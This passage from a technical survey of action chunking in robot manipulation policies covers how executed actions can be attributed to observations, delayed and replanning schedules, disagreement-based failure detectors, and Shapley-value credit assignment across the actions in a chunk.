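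where R is the region, i is the position and the average runs over several noise draws, with the same ε on both sides each time. Arm movements should be step-wise for this comparison. With absolute targets, a change at position 2 would shift every later target, and late positions would seem more sensitive than they are. The gripper needs its own measurement, for the reasons given in the previous section.

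The absolute size of the changes is less informative than their ratio. Here are two possible results, with invented numbers in millimetres.

| Result | Region covered | Position 0 | Position 10 | Position 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same evidence | Mug | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Same evidence | Plate | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Different evidence | Mug | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Different evidence | Plate | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

In the first result, the mug matters twice as much as the plate at every position, and later actions respond less to both. In the second, the mug matters eight times as much as the plate at position 0 but half as much at position 20, so one explanation for the whole chunk would be misleading.

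A grey patch may change the model's output just because it looks unfamiliar. Covering an equally large piece of empty table would show how much of the change comes from the patch itself. In a simulator, we could also move or remove the object and leave the rest of the image realistic.

The test takes little compute because one call returns the actions at all positions in the chunk. With ten regions and 20 noise draws, it takes 220 calls per observation, including those on the unaltered observation. *When to Switch* measured about 84 milliseconds per call for π0.5 on a workstation graphics card, so the test would take roughly 19 seconds per observation.

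A second run could separate the image's direct effect on position 20 from its indirect effect through other actions. We would cover the mug again but hold the states of all other action tokens at their original values, at every layer and denoising step. Any change that remains at position 20 came directly from the image and language tokens, and any part of the change that disappears depended on the rest of the chunk.

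## Which moment's observation explains an executed action?

Suppose the mug robot had executed its whole first chunk. Somebody nudged the mug just after the first image, so at time 6 the robot would have closed its fingers 1 cm short of the mug. We can connect the command to close the fingers, a[6|0], to an observation in three ways.

- The call used the image from time 0. The log tells us this.
- Some other moment may best predict what a human demonstrator does at this point in a grasp. This is a fact about the demonstrations.
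- An image from time 1 would have shown the mug at 7 cm and changed the command, if the robot had taken one. To establish this, we have to run the policy on a newer image.

The answers can be three different moments, and a failure analysis that mixes them up can blame the wrong part of the system.

### A chunk as a set of delayed policies

We can turn each position in a chunk into a separate policy. For position 5, we run the model at every step on the observation from five steps ago and execute only a[τ|τ − 5]. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, call this a delayed policy. Ordinary chunked execution with h = 10 cycles through the delayed policies with delays of 0 to 9 steps.

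To find which observation delay gives the best predictions of demonstrators' actions, they trained diffusion policies with 20-action chunks on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks. They trained on 25 human demonstrations per task and compared the policies' average predictions with the actions in 25 others. The error was lowest for observations ten steps old, or half a second at 20 steps per second. Every delay from 1 to 17 steps gave a lower error than the current observation.

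This is surprising, because if demonstrators reacted only to what they saw at that moment, an older observation couldn't contain more information about their action than the current one. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that the demonstrators' behaviour depended on the past, and also cite evidence that people update visually guided movements about 2 to 10 times a second, or once every 2 to 10 steps at this control rate.

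The exact figure of ten steps may also depend on the amount of training data. On LIBERO, chunked execution's advantage over single-step execution fell from 39 points with ten demonstrations per task to 20 points with 50.

### Why a pause makes the current image ambiguous

In one LIBERO-90 task, the robot has to open a cabinet's bottom drawer. Demonstrators moved the gripper down to the handle, stopped for several steps and then pulled. Lazzati and colleagues compared a single-step policy with a delayed one along a held-out demonstration. The two policies had similar errors except around step 80, where the demonstrator paused and the single-step policy did much worse.

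In a simplified example with invented numbers, every demonstrator waits for five steps at the handle and pulls on the sixth, and all six images look the same. A policy that uses only the current image learns to pull with probability 1/6 at each step. It has a 17% chance of pulling immediately, perhaps before the grip is secure, and an 11% chance of still waiting after 12 steps.

With a delay of six steps, the policy chooses these six actions from images in which the gripper was still approaching the handle. Each image shows a different distance to the handle, so the policy can time the pull correctly. It uses the six identical images afterwards, when the right action is always to keep pulling.

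The image that best predicts the start of the pull therefore shows the gripper before it reached the handle, but it probably didn't cause the demonstrator to pull. The demonstrator may have been waiting to feel sure of the grip, and the image only predicts when that wait will end.

Pauses explain only part of the benefit of chunking. Across the 90 tasks, Lazzati and colleagues found little correlation between how much a delay improved prediction and how much chunking improved success.

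### Success with older observations

They also tested different delays on moving robots in two simulated benchmarks, LIBERO and Robomimic. The table shows success rates in per cent. Tool Hang is a precise assembly task in Robomimic, where the policies received exact object positions instead of images.

| Execution | Observation age in steps | LIBERO-90 | Tool Hang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step | 0 | 68.9 | 28.0 |
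| Chunked | 0 to 9 in order | 89.2 | 75.2 |
| Fixed delay | 5 on LIBERO-90, 2 on Tool Hang | 94.0 | 51.6 |
| Random delay | 0 to 9, drawn at each step | 93.6 | 71.8 |

On LIBERO-90, a fixed delay beat chunking, so following one plan for several steps was not necessary. On Tool Hang, a fixed delay recovered only half the gain. Observation age alone can't explain this, because a fixed delay of four steps gave just 36.1% there, although chunked execution uses observations averaging 4.5 steps old.

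The best delay for prediction is not necessarily the best for control. In the LIBERO-90 prediction test, all delays from about five to 15 steps were close to the best. On LIBERO-10, however, success fell from 86.7% with observations five steps old to 74.5% at 12 steps and 64.1% at 15.

Another variant kept the observation schedule of chunked execution but sampled each action with a separate noise draw. It matched chunking on Tool Hang, at 75.2%, and reached 93.5% on LIBERO-90. The actions in a chunk don't seem to need a shared noise draw in these tasks. Lazzati and colleagues found that their policies rarely had several distinct options, so that result may not hold where the arm could pass an obstacle on either side.

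On a real Franka arm with three pick-and-place tasks, random delays performed as well as chunking or better, but a fixed delay did not always. These trials ran at 15 steps per second; at 50 to 60, delayed policies could not match chunking. The effect was also much smaller for π0.5, which already reached 96.7% on LIBERO's spatial tasks with single-step execution, compared with 58.1% for the diffusion policy. Lazzati and colleagues suspect that pauses had been removed from π0.5's training data.

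### The ensemble interpretation

Lazzati and colleagues explain the Tool Hang results by comparing a chunking policy to an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are combined. During training, the network learns to predict each demonstrated action from the current observation and from each of the 19 before it. This makes it act like 20 predictors, which use different inputs and make different errors. Execution with a fixed delay uses only one of them, while chunked and random execution use ten.

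The prediction errors in Robomimic support this. Temporal ensembling with equal weights gave a lower error than the chunk itself, close to that of an ensemble of separately trained networks. But when the robot executed these averages on Tool Hang, it succeeded in only 42.2% of attempts, far less often than with random delays.

The usual mathematical argument for ensembles applies to averaging the predictors' outputs. The expected error of a single predictor picked at random is the group's average error, so the argument can't by itself explain why random delays work. Errors from different delays may point in different directions and partly cancel out as the arm moves, whereas a fixed delay repeats the same error, but nobody has tested this directly.

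A real ensemble, which chose at random among five separately trained networks, did improve success, reaching 87.6% on Tool Hang. To attribute an action in this setup, the log would also need to record which network produced it.

### How old observations can keep errors small

Old observations can also help by keeping the robot's own mistakes out of the policy's input. Lazzati and colleagues prove this for a worst case, which a simple example can illustrate. Suppose the demonstrator moves straight ahead. At each step, the learned policy adds a sideways error e plus the robot's distance from the path in the observation.

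If the policy uses the current observation, the robot's distance from the path grows as e, 3e, 7e and so on, reaching 1,023e after ten steps. With chunks of five actions, the robot observes its position only twice and ends up 35e away. With a fixed delay of five steps, it ends up 20e away because the older observations were made when it was closer to the path.

By the theorem, the loss over an episode of L steps can grow as fast as 2^L with single-step execution. With chunks or a delay of k steps, the bound is proportional to (k + 1)^(L/k). For L = 100 and k = 10, 2^L is about 10^30, while (k + 1)^(L/k) is 11^10, or about 26 billion. These numbers don't predict a real robot's performance, but the proof shows that delay can limit errors as well as chunking does.

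The theorem requires smooth dynamics, so that two nearby states stay close under the same action. A slipping grasp can violate this condition. The theorem also requires accurate predictions at every position the robot uses, and it does not cover a person moving the mug. An old observation may omit the robot's own small errors, which helps, but it also omits the nudge to the mug.

### Predicting an action is not the same as causing it

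None of these results shows that a particular action relied on the observation from ten steps earlier. In chunked execution with h = 10, each command is based on an observation at most nine steps old. No command in those runs therefore came from the observation ten steps earlier, which best predicted demonstrators' actions on LIBERO-90.

We also can't infer from low error which inputs the network used. If the arm moves at a steady 1 cm per step, its joint readings from half a second ago predict its next movement almost as well as the current ones, so a policy could predict accurately from the old readings while ignoring the mug. To measure how much the policy relies on the mug, we have to change the mug in the old image and rerun the policy call with the same noise.

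Lazzati and colleagues intervened on the observation schedule and measured success rates, so their results show that the schedule affects success on average over many episodes. The results don't identify which observation was responsible for a particular command in a single episode.

### Would a newer observation have changed the action?

We can check a single command by rerunning the policy on newer images and comparing the actions for the same control time. In the mug example, rerunning the policy on the image from time 2 leaves the command for time 3 at 4 cm but changes the command for time 6 from "close" to 7 cm. The first image was already out of date at time 3, but this did not yet affect the command.

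A newer observation can also make an action worse, as it did for the slow-starting policy that Li and colleagues tested. Suppose a chunk's first three movements are 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 cm. If the robot replans at every step, it may move 0.1 cm three times. The newest image then changes the third movement from 1.0 to 0.1 cm only because the plan starts again. *ExRL* (2026) links such repeated starts to feature aliasing, meaning successive states look nearly the same to the policy.

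A policy's uncertainty is a poor guide to when a new image would help. Li and colleagues tested the entropy rule of Liang and colleagues on a conveyor belt, and it never beat the best fixed horizon. Entropy can be high because two routes are equally good, which a new image doesn't change, and it can be low even when an object is about to move. Sampling 20 chunks to measure entropy also doubled the wait for a new action, from about 0.14 to 0.29 seconds.

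### Spatial Attention

A better guide might be how strongly the action depends on the observation. Park, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Attention*, define a measure of this sensitivity:

Att(o) = average over actions a of |∇_o log π(a|o)|²

Here π(a|o) is the probability density of action a given observation o. The measure is large when a small change in the observation makes the actions the policy would have chosen much more or less likely. Despite its name, it is unrelated to a transformer's attention weights, such as those AutoHorizon uses.

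Suppose the action is a target position that shifts by 1 cm for every centimetre the mug moves, with a random spread of 1 cm. For a normal distribution, Att is the squared slope divided by the squared spread, so it is 1 per square centimetre. If the spread falls to 0.5 cm, Att rises to 4. An entropy rule would favour replanning later for the narrower distribution, while Spatial Attention favours replanning sooner because the target has to be more precise.

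To turn sensitivity into a schedule, Park and colleagues assume that the scene drifts randomly after each observation. At observation age u, the drift has variance b²·u^(2γ), where b sets its size and γ how quickly it grows. The old action then becomes less likely under the true observation. The expected drop in its log-probability is roughly

D(u) = ½ · Att · b² · u^(2γ)

Averaging this over an execution horizon of h steps gives

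b² · Att · h^(2γ) / (2(2γ + 1))

With a replanning rate of ρ = 1/h calls per step, the cost at each moment is proportional to Att · ρ^(−2γ). If the total number of calls is fixed, the best schedule is one where an extra call would save equally much in every phase of the task. Otherwise, moving a call from one phase to another would reduce the total cost. The saving from a slightly higher rate is the derivative of the cost, so

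2γ · Att · ρ^(−2γ−1) = constant, and therefore ρ ∝ Att^(1/(2γ+1))

When γ = 1/2, the variance grows in proportion to time, as in a random walk, and the rate is proportional to the square root of Att. Quadrupling the sensitivity therefore doubles the rate and halves the execution horizon. When γ = 1, the typical drift grows in proportion to time, and quadrupling the sensitivity shortens the horizon by only 37%.

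Consider a task with 40 steps of transport at Att = 1 and 40 steps of grasping at Att = 4, with 12 calls available and γ = 1/2. The best schedule makes four calls during transport, ten steps apart, and eight during grasping, five steps apart. Its total cost is 10% lower than that of evenly spaced calls.

Nie and colleagues get a similar pattern from movement speed alone. In one successful bowl-stacking run, their robot executed about 30 actions at a time during transport, seven near the final alignment and 43 afterwards.

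### What the disturbance experiments show

Park and colleagues estimate Att with separate networks trained on the demonstrations. For images, they measure it in a compressed representation because most pixels are irrelevant to the task. Another network predicts how Att will change over the chunk, and the robot replans once the sum of the predicted values, each raised to the power 1/(2γ+1), exceeds a threshold.

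They tested this in two simulated tasks where the object moves sideways as the gripper approaches. They compared four diffusion-type policies, with state or image inputs, against the same policies with a fixed horizon of equal average length. Success rose in 15 of 16 comparisons and stayed at 68% in the other, for an average gain of 7 points across all 16. Some gains were only two or three points, less than the variation between training checkpoints.

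The effect was larger on a real arm that had to pick up a cube from a moving slider. The arm succeeded in 42% of 50 attempts with a fixed horizon of eight steps and in 92% with Spatial Attention, even though the average horizon with Spatial Attention was slightly longer, at 8.3 steps. The fixed-horizon robot usually missed because it was still following an old chunk as it closed in on the cube.

Since the policy network was the same in both conditions, most of the fixed-horizon failures must have come from the timing of observations. Spatial Attention wasn't compared with a simpler rule, such as replanning more often near the cube, so the result doesn't show that it is the best way to choose that timing.

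High Spatial Attention also isn't evidence about the cause of a particular command, because the separate networks estimate how actions vary with observations in the demonstrations, and the deployed policy may have learned a different dependence. The forecast indicates when missing a nudge after the image is captured would be harmful, but it can't detect the nudge.

### Stale observation or misreading?

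An observation is stale if the scene has since changed in a way that matters for the action. A misreading is a wrong response to an observation that contained the necessary information. For example, if the gripper closes at 6 cm when the mug is at 7 cm, it is responding to a stale observation if the mug moved from 6 to 7 cm after the image was taken, but the action is a misreading if the mug was at 7 cm all along.

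Failures after a sudden change can seem to come from stale actions when they have another cause. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) changed the scene during simulated tasks and compared each run with one that had the same actions up to that point but no change. Robots often executed actions predicted before the change, with a median of two for π0.5 and seven for two other policies. But success remained 11 to 23 points lower with the change than without it at every replanning interval tested.

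They also moved the camera before the robot's first observation. The success rate fell from 68.2% to 1.3% for the model X-VLA and from 79.5% to 51.3% for π0.5. Stale observations can't explain these losses, because no observation came from the old view. X-VLA did somewhat better, at 12.4%, when the camera moved mid-task instead. Across three policies, 84 cases succeeded with the new view from the start but failed when it appeared mid-task. In 13 of them, after the change, the robot executed no actions predicted from the old view.

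*CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) made this comparison more precise by introducing each change either at the start of an instruction or during the movement, after identical earlier actions. Across ten policies, changes to what the robot saw, such as sensor noise or a shifted camera, reduced performance by 5.4 points less when introduced mid-movement than at the start. Timing had no detectable effect for changes to objects or the robot itself.

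Actions planned from an older observation can even be better than those planned from a newer one, if the older observation is more reliable. X-VLA executes 20 actions per call, and much of its advantage when the view changed mid-movement came from actions it had already planned from the clear view. It lost most of that advantage when Pakdamansavoji discarded those actions and made it plan from the altered view.

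After the target block moved, only 27 of 150 failed runs passed through its old position. The gripper turned towards the new position within a few steps in both failed and successful runs. In most of the failed runs, the robot had apparently detected the move and failed later for another reason. The cube on the slider, by contrast, keeps moving, so each new observation starts to go out of date immediately.

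Without such controlled runs, the type of error only hints at the cause. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) attributes grasp errors mainly to inaccurate object localisation and depth noise, and links badly timed releases to controller latency and poor synchronisation. But an old image can also put the gripper in the wrong place, so an off-target grasp doesn't prove that the model misinterpreted the image.

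To diagnose a particular failure, we can take the earliest wrong command, at time τ, and find the newest observation that could have influenced it. With an inference delay of d steps, this is the observation from time τ − d. We then rerun the policy on that observation and on the one that actually produced the command, with perhaps 20 noise draws each, and compare the actions for time τ. The table assumes that the observation actually used gives a wrong action in most draws.

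| Was the observation used still accurate at τ? | Action from the newest usable observation | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | Right | Stale observation |
| No | Wrong, although it shows the change | Misreading of the new scene |
| No | Wrong, because the change came later | Inference delay |
| Yes | Wrong | Misreading |
| Yes | Right | Misreading that a second look would have corrected |

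If the observation actually used gives the right action in most noise draws, the wrong command probably came from an unlucky draw. Judging whether an action was right requires knowing where the objects really were, from a simulator or a separate measurement. We should also check observations between the one used and the one at time τ, since a correction at τ may come too late to save the grasp.

The drawer task doesn't fit any of these rows. If a single-step policy pulls too early, it is acting on a fresh image and may not have misread it, because the image doesn't show how long the gripper has been waiting. Giving the policy an older observation or a record of recent actions could help, but replanning more often would not.

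## What does disagreement between overlapping chunks show?

For time 6, the mug robot's first call predicted "close" and the three later calls predicted 7 cm, because somebody nudged the mug after the first image. In a real log, two candidates may also differ because random sampling produced a different valid plan, or because the older call was predicting further ahead, where errors are larger.

### Resampling both calls

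To separate these causes, we can rerun each call on its logged observation several times, with fresh noise each time. If X is the older call's action for some moment and Y is the newer call's, then

average of (X − Y)² = (mean of X − mean of Y)² + variance of X + variance of Y

The first term measures variation between the calls, and the two variances measure variation within them. The three invented cases below each list four draws from each call for time 6, in centimetres. The second case shows sideways positions.

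| Case | Draws from call at t = 2 | Draws from call at t = 4 | Between calls | Within calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug moved between the images | 5.9, 6.0, 6.0, 6.1 | 6.9, 7.0, 7.0, 7.1 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Two routes round an obstacle | −3, −3, 3, 3 | −3, −3, 3, 3 | 0 | 18 |
| Older call less certain | 5.5, 5.8, 6.2, 6.5 | 5.9, 6.0, 6.0, 6.1 | 0 | 0.15 |

In the obstacle case, the newer observation did not change the options, but the two actions are 6 cm apart half the time, so this case looks the most alarming if the log holds only one draw per call. In the mug case, the gap is only about 1 cm, but it remains with fresh noise.

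Four draws are rarely enough. With the spread in the obstacle case, the difference between two four-draw means has a standard error of 2.1 cm, so a 2 cm difference could easily be due to chance. With 32 draws per mean, it falls to 0.75 cm.

Comparing means can also miss a real change. If somebody removes the obstacle, the newer call may predict 0 every time, which is also the mean of −3 and 3. Comparing the whole distributions is safer. One common measure, the maximum mean discrepancy, compares how similar draws are within each call with how similar they are across the two calls.

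Resampling can't fully separate the effect of new evidence from that of prediction distance, because the newer candidate always has a newer observation and an earlier position in its chunk. A simulator can help by replaying the episode without the nudge. Suppose the older call predicts 6.2 cm on average, and the newer call predicts 7.0 cm with the nudge and 6.0 cm without it. The gap between the calls is 0.8 cm. The nudge contributes +1.0 cm, and the remaining −0.2 cm comes from predicting less far ahead and from ordinary changes in the scene. On a real robot, the usual gap between the same two positions in uneventful runs gives a rougher baseline. That baseline is also the only option for a deterministic policy, which has no variation within calls.

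### Monitors that score disagreement

Several failure detectors treat disagreement as a warning sign. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first, STAC. It samples a batch of chunks at each call to the policy and measures the statistical distance between consecutive batches over their overlapping actions. It adds up these distances over the episode and raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold set from successful runs.

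Agia and colleagues compare batches of chunks because two single chunks can differ widely when several plans are valid. On PushT, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target, STAC was the only method with a balanced accuracy above 90% (the average of the share of failures it detected and the share of successes it did not flag). Variation among the outputs of a single call was a poor signal of failure there, since outputs also varied in successful runs. In a simulated task where two robots close a box, STAC classified 96% of episodes correctly. On a real robot pushing a chair, it detected eight of ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successes.

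A running sum also grows with the length of the episode, and failed episodes are often the longest. In the data behind *RESCUE* (2026), a study of such monitors, every failure was a timeout after 220 steps, and counting chunk boundaries alone separated failures from successes perfectly. Episode length probably doesn't fully explain STAC's results, because Agia and colleagues found that its score also grew faster in failed runs.

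*Rewind-IL* (Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler score called TIDE, which needs only one chunk per call. TIDE is the mean squared difference between the new chunk and the plan averaged from earlier chunks. On six real two-armed tasks with ACT policies, it reached an average balanced accuracy of 0.95, compared with 0.78 for the best alternative. ACT failed four to nine times in 20 undisturbed attempts per task, so these accuracies are probably based on few failures. On towel folding, TIDE caught only half of the failures.

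Zheng and colleagues set the TIDE threshold so high that only 0.1% of moments in successful runs exceeded it. When they let 5% exceed it, balanced accuracy fell to 0.51, little better than guessing, because TIDE also spikes when the robot moves from one subtask to the next. So a single spike is weak evidence that something has gone wrong.

ACC, from Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, tries to ignore isolated spikes. It takes the average gap between the old chunk's discarded actions and the new chunk, then divides it by the range of gripper positions in the overlap. A gap of 1 cm scores 0.1 if the gripper covers 10 cm and 0.5 if it covers only 2 cm, where precision usually matters more. The score is then smoothed:

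new score = 0.9 · previous score + 0.1 · current gap

One gap of 0.5 raises the score by only 0.05, but ten in a row raise it to about 0.33.

Seligmann and colleagues compared ACC with STAC, which used 32 samples per call. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector. On LIBERO-Plus, a harder version of LIBERO, STAC averaged 1.00 with X-VLA but only 0.45 with π0.5, while ACC averaged 0.96 with X-VLA and 0.75 with π0.5. On six real tasks, STAC ranged from 0.18 to 0.98 and ACC from 0.60 to 1.00. Seligmann and colleagues suggest that ACC does well because it compares only the chunks the robot used, not the alternatives it might have sampled.

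This is compatible with the case for batches because the two methods measure different things. In the obstacle case above, a robot could switch between left and right at every call and eventually hit the obstacle. STAC would detect no change, because the policy offers the same two routes in the same proportions at each call. ACC would detect every switch. For attribution, comparing batches shows whether the observation changed the policy's options, while comparing single chunks shows whether the robot's actual plan changed.

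Both kinds of monitor need time to build up evidence. At the first call, there is no earlier chunk to compare. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) tested one model under one kind of change and found that disagreement between chunks took about 12 steps to become a reasonably good predictor of failure. If a robot executes each chunk to the end, its chunks don't overlap, so there is no disagreement to score.

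### When the software selects for agreement

Some systems also act on disagreement. SGAC, a method that Zhao and colleagues mention in their work on dynamic execution horizons, uses the similarity of consecutive chunks to set how many actions to execute. *Bidirectional Decoding*, by Liu, Hamid and colleagues (2024), selects the new chunk partly for its agreement with the old one.

At each step, the method samples 16 chunks and scores each one in two ways. The backward score is the distance to the previously chosen chunk over the overlapping actions:

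backward score = Σ 0.5^i · |new action − old action for the same time|

Here i is the position in the overlap, so each action counts half as much as the one before it. The forward score favours chunks that resemble other samples from the trained policy and differ from samples from an undertrained version. The robot follows the chunk with the best total score. Across seven simulated tasks, this method improved performance by a relative 32% over following a single random sample at each step.

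Selection makes agreement much more likely. Suppose half of all samples follow the old plan while it is still good, but only 10% do once a new observation has made it a bad choice. With one sample per call, agreement is five times as likely when the plan is good, so it is useful evidence. With 16 samples, the chance that at least one agrees is almost 100% when the plan is good, but still 81% when it is bad (1 − 0.9¹⁶). If the software always picked the sample closest to the old plan, agreement would be only about 1.2 times as likely with a good plan as with a bad one.

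Liu and colleagues warn that the old chunk may be a poor guide after an unexpected movement, and they designed the forward score to counter this. The score should make the method keep a bad plan less often than in the example, but how much less depends on the policy and the task. To recover the lost evidence, we need to log all 16 samples and count how many agreed before selection. The same problem affects real-time chunking, where the old chunk steers the new one during generation.

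To attribute a selected command, we also have to consider the old chunk as a cause. We can test this by keeping the 16 samples fixed, replacing the old chunk and repeating the selection. If this selects a different sample, the command depended on the old chunk, even though the newest call generated every number in the command.

### Taking the median instead of the average

When the command is a weighted average of the candidates, one very wrong candidate can shift it by an amount that grows with the error. Jiang replaces the average with a median, taken separately for each number in the action. If fewer than half of the candidates come from faulty calls, the median stays within the range of the sound ones, however extreme the faulty values are.

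Jiang tested this with blank camera frames, like those a camera driver might return after a timeout. The simulated robot had to move a can into a bin. The table shows success rates for a diffusion policy.

| Blanked calls in every seven | Weighted average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.510 | 0.690 |
| 3 | 0.120 | 0.185 |
| 4 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The median recovers about a third of the loss when two calls in seven are blanked. Two or three of the seven or eight candidates for each command would come from blanked calls, which is always fewer than half once the episode is under way. The median therefore stayed within the range of the sound candidates, but the robot still failed in 31% of attempts. Jiang's explanation is that a policy without an image often proposes a wrong action inside that range, which a median can't reject.

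The median also changes how we assign credit. In the earlier example, the four sideways movements were 0, 0, 0.2 and 1.0 cm, and the newest call was the first whose observation included an obstacle. The median is 0.1 cm, halfway between the two middle values.

| Candidate, oldest first | Change in command if it were 0.01 cm larger | Command without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.005 | 0.2 |
| 0 | +0.005 | 0.2 |
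| 0.2 | +0.005 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

A gradient would give the newest call no credit, because a small change to its prediction doesn't change the command. Removing the call, however, lowers the command from 0.1 cm to 0. Both results are correct, because the command depends on the newest prediction being above the middle but not on how far above it is. Any prediction of 0.2 cm or more would have given the same command. With the weighted average, the same call supplied 83% of the command.

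The median treats the newest candidate as an outlier here, although it is the only one based on an image of the obstacle. If the next two calls also predict 1.0 cm and the oldest candidate drops out each time, the median rises from 0.1 to 0.6 and then 1.0 cm, while the average rises from about 0.3 to 0.55 and then 0.80 cm. The median responds less at first but reaches the new value sooner.

When an action contains several numbers, the median may take the sideways movement from one call and the height from another. In one of Jiang's tests with corrupted inputs, the resulting action matched a complete candidate in only 0.03% of time steps, so each number needs its own attribution. A medoid, the candidate closest to all the others, avoids this because the robot executes one call's action unchanged, although the other calls still influence which candidate is chosen. Two versions of the medoid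 did about as well as the median in Jiang's tests.

### Errors that all candidates share

If a knocked camera makes every call aim 2 cm too far to the left, the chunks can agree perfectly and the gripper will still miss. Let b(τ) be an error that affects every candidate for time τ equally. The difference between the candidates from two calls, at times s and t, is then

(a[τ|s] + b(τ)) − (a[τ|t] + b(τ)) = a[τ|s] − a[τ|t]

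An error shared by all the candidates cancels out when they are compared, whatever its size. Jiang proves that a score can't detect such an error if shifting all the candidates together leaves the score unchanged. This applies to STAC and TIDE, and to ACC if the shift is roughly constant over the overlap. Averages and medians can't remove the error either, because they shift by the same amount. Adding 2 cm to each of the four candidates above moves the median from 0.1 to 2.1 cm.

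Jiang also tested the monitors with a fixed pattern in the scene that misled the policy in nearly the same way at every call. The policy's success rate fell to 4%. With thresholds set by the rules in the original papers, TIDE never raised an alarm and ACC raised one in only 2% of episodes. Their scores were still usually higher than in normal episodes, so the chunks disagreed somewhat, but almost never enough to cross the thresholds. In a related test, 19% of attempts succeeded with either the average or the median.

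Overlapping calls share a network, a camera and an instruction, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements. Four candidates that all place the mug at 7 cm may repeat the same calibration error. A second camera or a separate measurement of the mug's position could reveal that error.

A policy can also carry out the wrong plan consistently. When Agia and colleagues tested STAC on such failures, including stalling and drifting away from the task, it detected only 44%. They added a vision-language model to assess from video whether the robot was making progress. Together, the two detected 93%, while the false alarm rate rose by 7%.

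Seligmann and colleagues instead combine ACC with a measure of how far the network's internal features are from those in its training data. This can flag a robot that keeps repeating a failed movement, even if its chunks agree. But if the robot confidently ignores an instruction, both its features and its actions can look normal, and the combined detector may miss the failure too.

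## How much credit for an outcome belongs to each action in a chunk?

Overlapping chunks can agree on a grasp that misses the mug, so their agreement doesn't measure what an action achieved. To measure that, we have to compare the outcome with what would have happened without the action.

In an invented example, a robot executes all three actions in a chunk. The first moves the hand 1 cm sideways to line it up with the mug, the second moves it slightly forward, and the third closes the fingers. The grasp requires both the first and third actions. The hand is already close enough to the mug, so the second makes no difference.

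### Removing one action at a time

The simplest measure, leave-one-out credit, is the outcome with all the actions minus the outcome without the action being credited. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the alignment gets 1, the forward movement 0 and the closing 1. These credits correctly show whether the grasp depended on each action, but they add up to 2 for a single grasp, so they aren't shares of the outcome.

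Leave-one-out credit can also be too low. The mug robot's first chunk ended with two "close" commands. If either one alone is enough to hold the mug, removing one changes nothing, so each gets 0 credit, even though removing both would lose the grasp.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid both problems. We add the actions one at a time, in every possible order, and average how much each action improves the outcome when we add it.

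| Order of adding | Action that completes the grasp |
|---|---|
| align, forward, close | close |
| align, close, forward | close |
| forward, align, close | close |
| forward, close, align | align |
| close, align, forward | align |
| close, forward, align | align |

The alignment and the closing each complete the grasp in three of six orders, so the credits are one half, zero and one half. For n actions, the general formula is

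φ_i = Σ_S |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)!/n! · [v(S with i) − v(S)]

S stands for each possible set of the other actions, and v(S) is the outcome when the robot keeps the actions in S and something else replaces the rest. Calculating the Shapley values exactly for n actions requires 2ⁿ outcomes, which is 8 for three actions, 1,024 for ten and about 34 million for 25. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) estimates the values from a sample of these sets. Each sampled set updates the estimates for all the actions, and the sampling favours very small and very large sets because they have the most weight in the formula.

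### What takes the place of a removed action?

A robot has to do something at every control step, so we have to replace an action rather than leave it out. One option is to replace it with no movement. If the actions are step-wise deltas, replacing the first with zero leaves the hand 1 cm off for the rest of the chunk, and the grasp fails, as assumed above.

With absolute targets, the natural replacement for an action is the previous target. The sideways targets are 1 cm at all three positions. If we replace the first, the second still lines up the hand before the fingers close. The grasp therefore needs the closing action and at least one of the first two, so the Shapley values are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. The robot's original movement is the same in both cases, but the credits differ because each absolute target can correct for a missing one before it. On a robot that controls forces, a zero command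 could let the arm drop, and the removed action would get credit for holding it up.

Another option is to draw the replacement from the policy itself. Suppose the policy lines up the hand in 50% of draws and closes the fingers in 90%, independently, so it succeeds 45% of the time. With step-wise deltas, replacing the first action lowers success by 0.5 on average, replacing the third lowers it by 0.1, and replacing both lowers it by 0.55. The Shapley values for the first, second and third actions are 0.475, 0 and 0.075. Closing the fingers gets little credit because the policy usually does it anyway, even though the grasp depended on it.

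Li, Lee and Bareinboim show a similar shift in a small grid world, where an agent picks up a key, opens a door and reaches a goal in 13 steps. When the replacements were random actions, nearly all steps got similar credit, with somewhat less after the door. When the replacements came from a navigator that takes the shortest path and ignores walls, the steps after the door got almost no credit, because the navigator would have taken them too. In both cases, picking up the key got about as much credit as opening the door, despite earning no immediate reward.

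The method needs some changes for chunks. If replacing an action changes the situation, the simulated agent chooses its later actions afresh. A robot partway through a chunk carries out the remaining actions as predicted, so we should keep those actions fixed and let only later model calls respond to the change. Sampling a single replacement action is also a problem, because an action taken from a new chunk may go left around an obstacle while the actions before and after it go right.

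### One value for the whole chunk

Reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error, has the related problem of determining which earlier decisions to encourage when a reward arrives, often only at the end of a task. Many methods train a critic to estimate Q(s, a), the total future reward after action a in state s, with each reward multiplied by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for each step of delay.

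The usual update moves Q(s_t, a_t) towards r_t + γ·Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}), where r_t is the reward at time t. Each update therefore carries information about a distant reward back by only one step. Adding up the rewards over h steps speeds this up but biases the value estimate if the data come from an older policy. Suppose the old policy lined up the hand but did not close the fingers. The update would give the alignment a low value, even if the current policy would have closed the fingers.

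Li, Zhou and Levine (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking*, avoid this by giving the critic the whole chunk. Their method, Q-chunking, uses the update

Q(s_t, a_t … a_{t+h−1}) ← r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + … + γ^(h−1)·r_{t+h−1} + γ^h·Q(s_{t+h}, next chunk)

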